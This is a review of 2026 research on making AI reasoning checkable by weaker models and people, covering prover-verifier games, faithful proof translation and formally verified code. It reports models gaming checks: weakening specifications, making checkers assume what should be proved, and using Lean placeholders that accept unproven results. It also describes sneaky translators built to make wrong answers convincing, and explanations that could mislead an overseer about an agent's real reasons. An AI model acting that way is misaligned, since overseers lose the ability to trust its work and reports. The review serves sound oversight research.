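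*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 models by how much their reasoning helped weaker models reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so high accuracy doesn't rule out helpful reasoning.

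### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee built a version of this, the decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer so that it can avoid it, writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

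This changes the definition of completeness. In the original game, the helpful prover had to be right every time. In the decoupled game, the verifier only has to accept the translation when the solver's answer is right, so the solver's mistakes don't count against the translator.

The experiment tested small, fairly old models on 1,024 school mathematics problems. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters served as solver and translator, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

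| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover, trained in a game like the original | 22.3% |

The translator therefore barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the original game probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kim and Lee's single prover lost far more accuracy than Kirchner's did. They acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the gap.

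The paper didn't test whether people could check the translations more accurately or quickly. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but these features can make an answer look better without making it easier to check. This matters because 43% of the translated answers were still wrong. In those cases, a good translation would make the solver's mistake easier to see instead of just making the answer tidier.

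In the theoretical game, the translator has to argue for the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so it has the same job as the sneaky translator. The training reward reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses points, but a less convincing one loses more. The best strategy is to be slightly more convincing than average. Human trials would need to measure how often people approve wrong answers before and after translation.

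### Can a translation be faithful?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. They prove that translations are faithful when the game reaches its ideal equilibrium, and in practice the answers matched 99.8% of the time. For problems with a short final answer, a developer can guarantee a match by having a program reject any translation that changes the answer.

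The translation can still use different reasoning from the solver's. This is fine for a rater who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because a valid argument establishes the answer however the solver found it. But an overseer who wants to know why an AI agent chose an action could be misled, since the translator could give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

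Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* They translated proofs from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One of Euclid's proofs shows that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes the sides are unequal and derives a contradiction. A Lean proof that flips the triangle over is also valid, but it doesn't show whether Euclid's own argument works.

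Mao and colleagues require a translation of Euclid's proofs to cover every sentence, keep the order, and use each cited result where Euclid does. Programs can check these three conditions. Each piece of the translation must also make a single claim and express it accurately, which human experts have to check. In 127 blinded reviews, people favoured these translations 2.89 times as often as earlier ones. The work also exposed at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two wrong citations in the translated text.

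They argue that complete faithfulness is impossible. Written proofs leave out steps that readers find obvious, and a formal translation has to fill them in. A translator that explains an AI's answer to a rater has a similar problem. The rater may not be able to follow an explanation that leaves a gap, but filling the gap may hide a weakness in the original reasoning.

### Code and proofs that a computer can check

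A formal proof removes the need for a person to check each step, but is much harder to produce than an answer. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve programming problems and prove that their programs met a precise description of the task, called a specification. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, but produced correct code together with a specification and a proof for only 6.76%.

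Training can narrow this gap. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for each part of a proof that a program could verify. The share of tasks with fully verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. On a set of real software problems, the share of fixes that passed the projects' own tests also rose, from 59.6% to 72.5%. So training for provable code can improve ordinary performance too, although the last comparison is with the untrained model, not one trained only to pass tests.

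These models received the specification and only had to write the code and the proof. Without safeguards, a model can earn the reward by weakening the specification or making the checker assume what the model should prove, so Ma and colleagues penalised both. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 apparently successful Lean proofs because they used a placeholder that accepts a result without proof. A program can detect this placeholder, but it can't detect that the specification is wrong. If the specification for the loan program defined interest as 6% of the sum borrowed, a flawless proof would certify the answer of £600.

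The remaining human check can be short but difficult. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined the Lean files for ten mathematical results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The statements a person needs to read make up 0.263% of the material, but they contain 218 definitions written specially for these results, and an expert has to compare each with its usual meaning. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully do this, because to check a formal statement against what someone meant, it would need a formal version of that meaning, and a person would have to judge whether that version was right.

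A proof that a computer accepts may be hard for people to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73% in a large library of human proofs. Linking a readable proof to its formal version may help. In *Explorable Proofs* (2026), people who could explore such links answered comprehension questions more accurately than people who used a chatbot, but the study had only 16 participants.

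### When there is no answer key

The prover-verifier games need problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. Most requests for advice or analysis have no known correct answer. If a developer trained the verifier on hurried raters' verdicts instead, it would learn any preference the raters had for polished but worse answers, and the "helpful" prover would learn to write more of them.

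Experts with plenty of time could supply better labels, but checkability training was meant to avoid relying on so much expert time. The effort would be worthwhile if training on a small set of careful labels, or on mathematics, also made other kinds of answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues hope it would, but they trained on only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this.

Clear steps may also help less when the checker lacks the relevant facts. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether reasoning was correct. On mathematics problems, the weak models did better with reasoning from the models that had ranked as more helpful. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once they controlled for the reasoning's length. The researchers suggest that a checker can redo a calculation but can't derive a scientific fact it doesn't know. They didn't test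 people, but a rater who doesn't know the right dose of a drug would face the same problem.

A program can check some parts of an open-ended answer, such as the arithmetic in a report and whether each quotation appears in its source. A developer could reward answers that pass these checks. Raters would then have more time for what the program can't judge, such as whether a quotation supports the claim beside it or whether the report leaves out something important. Nobody in the work described here has tested whether this helps hurried raters, or how much it would reduce accuracy.
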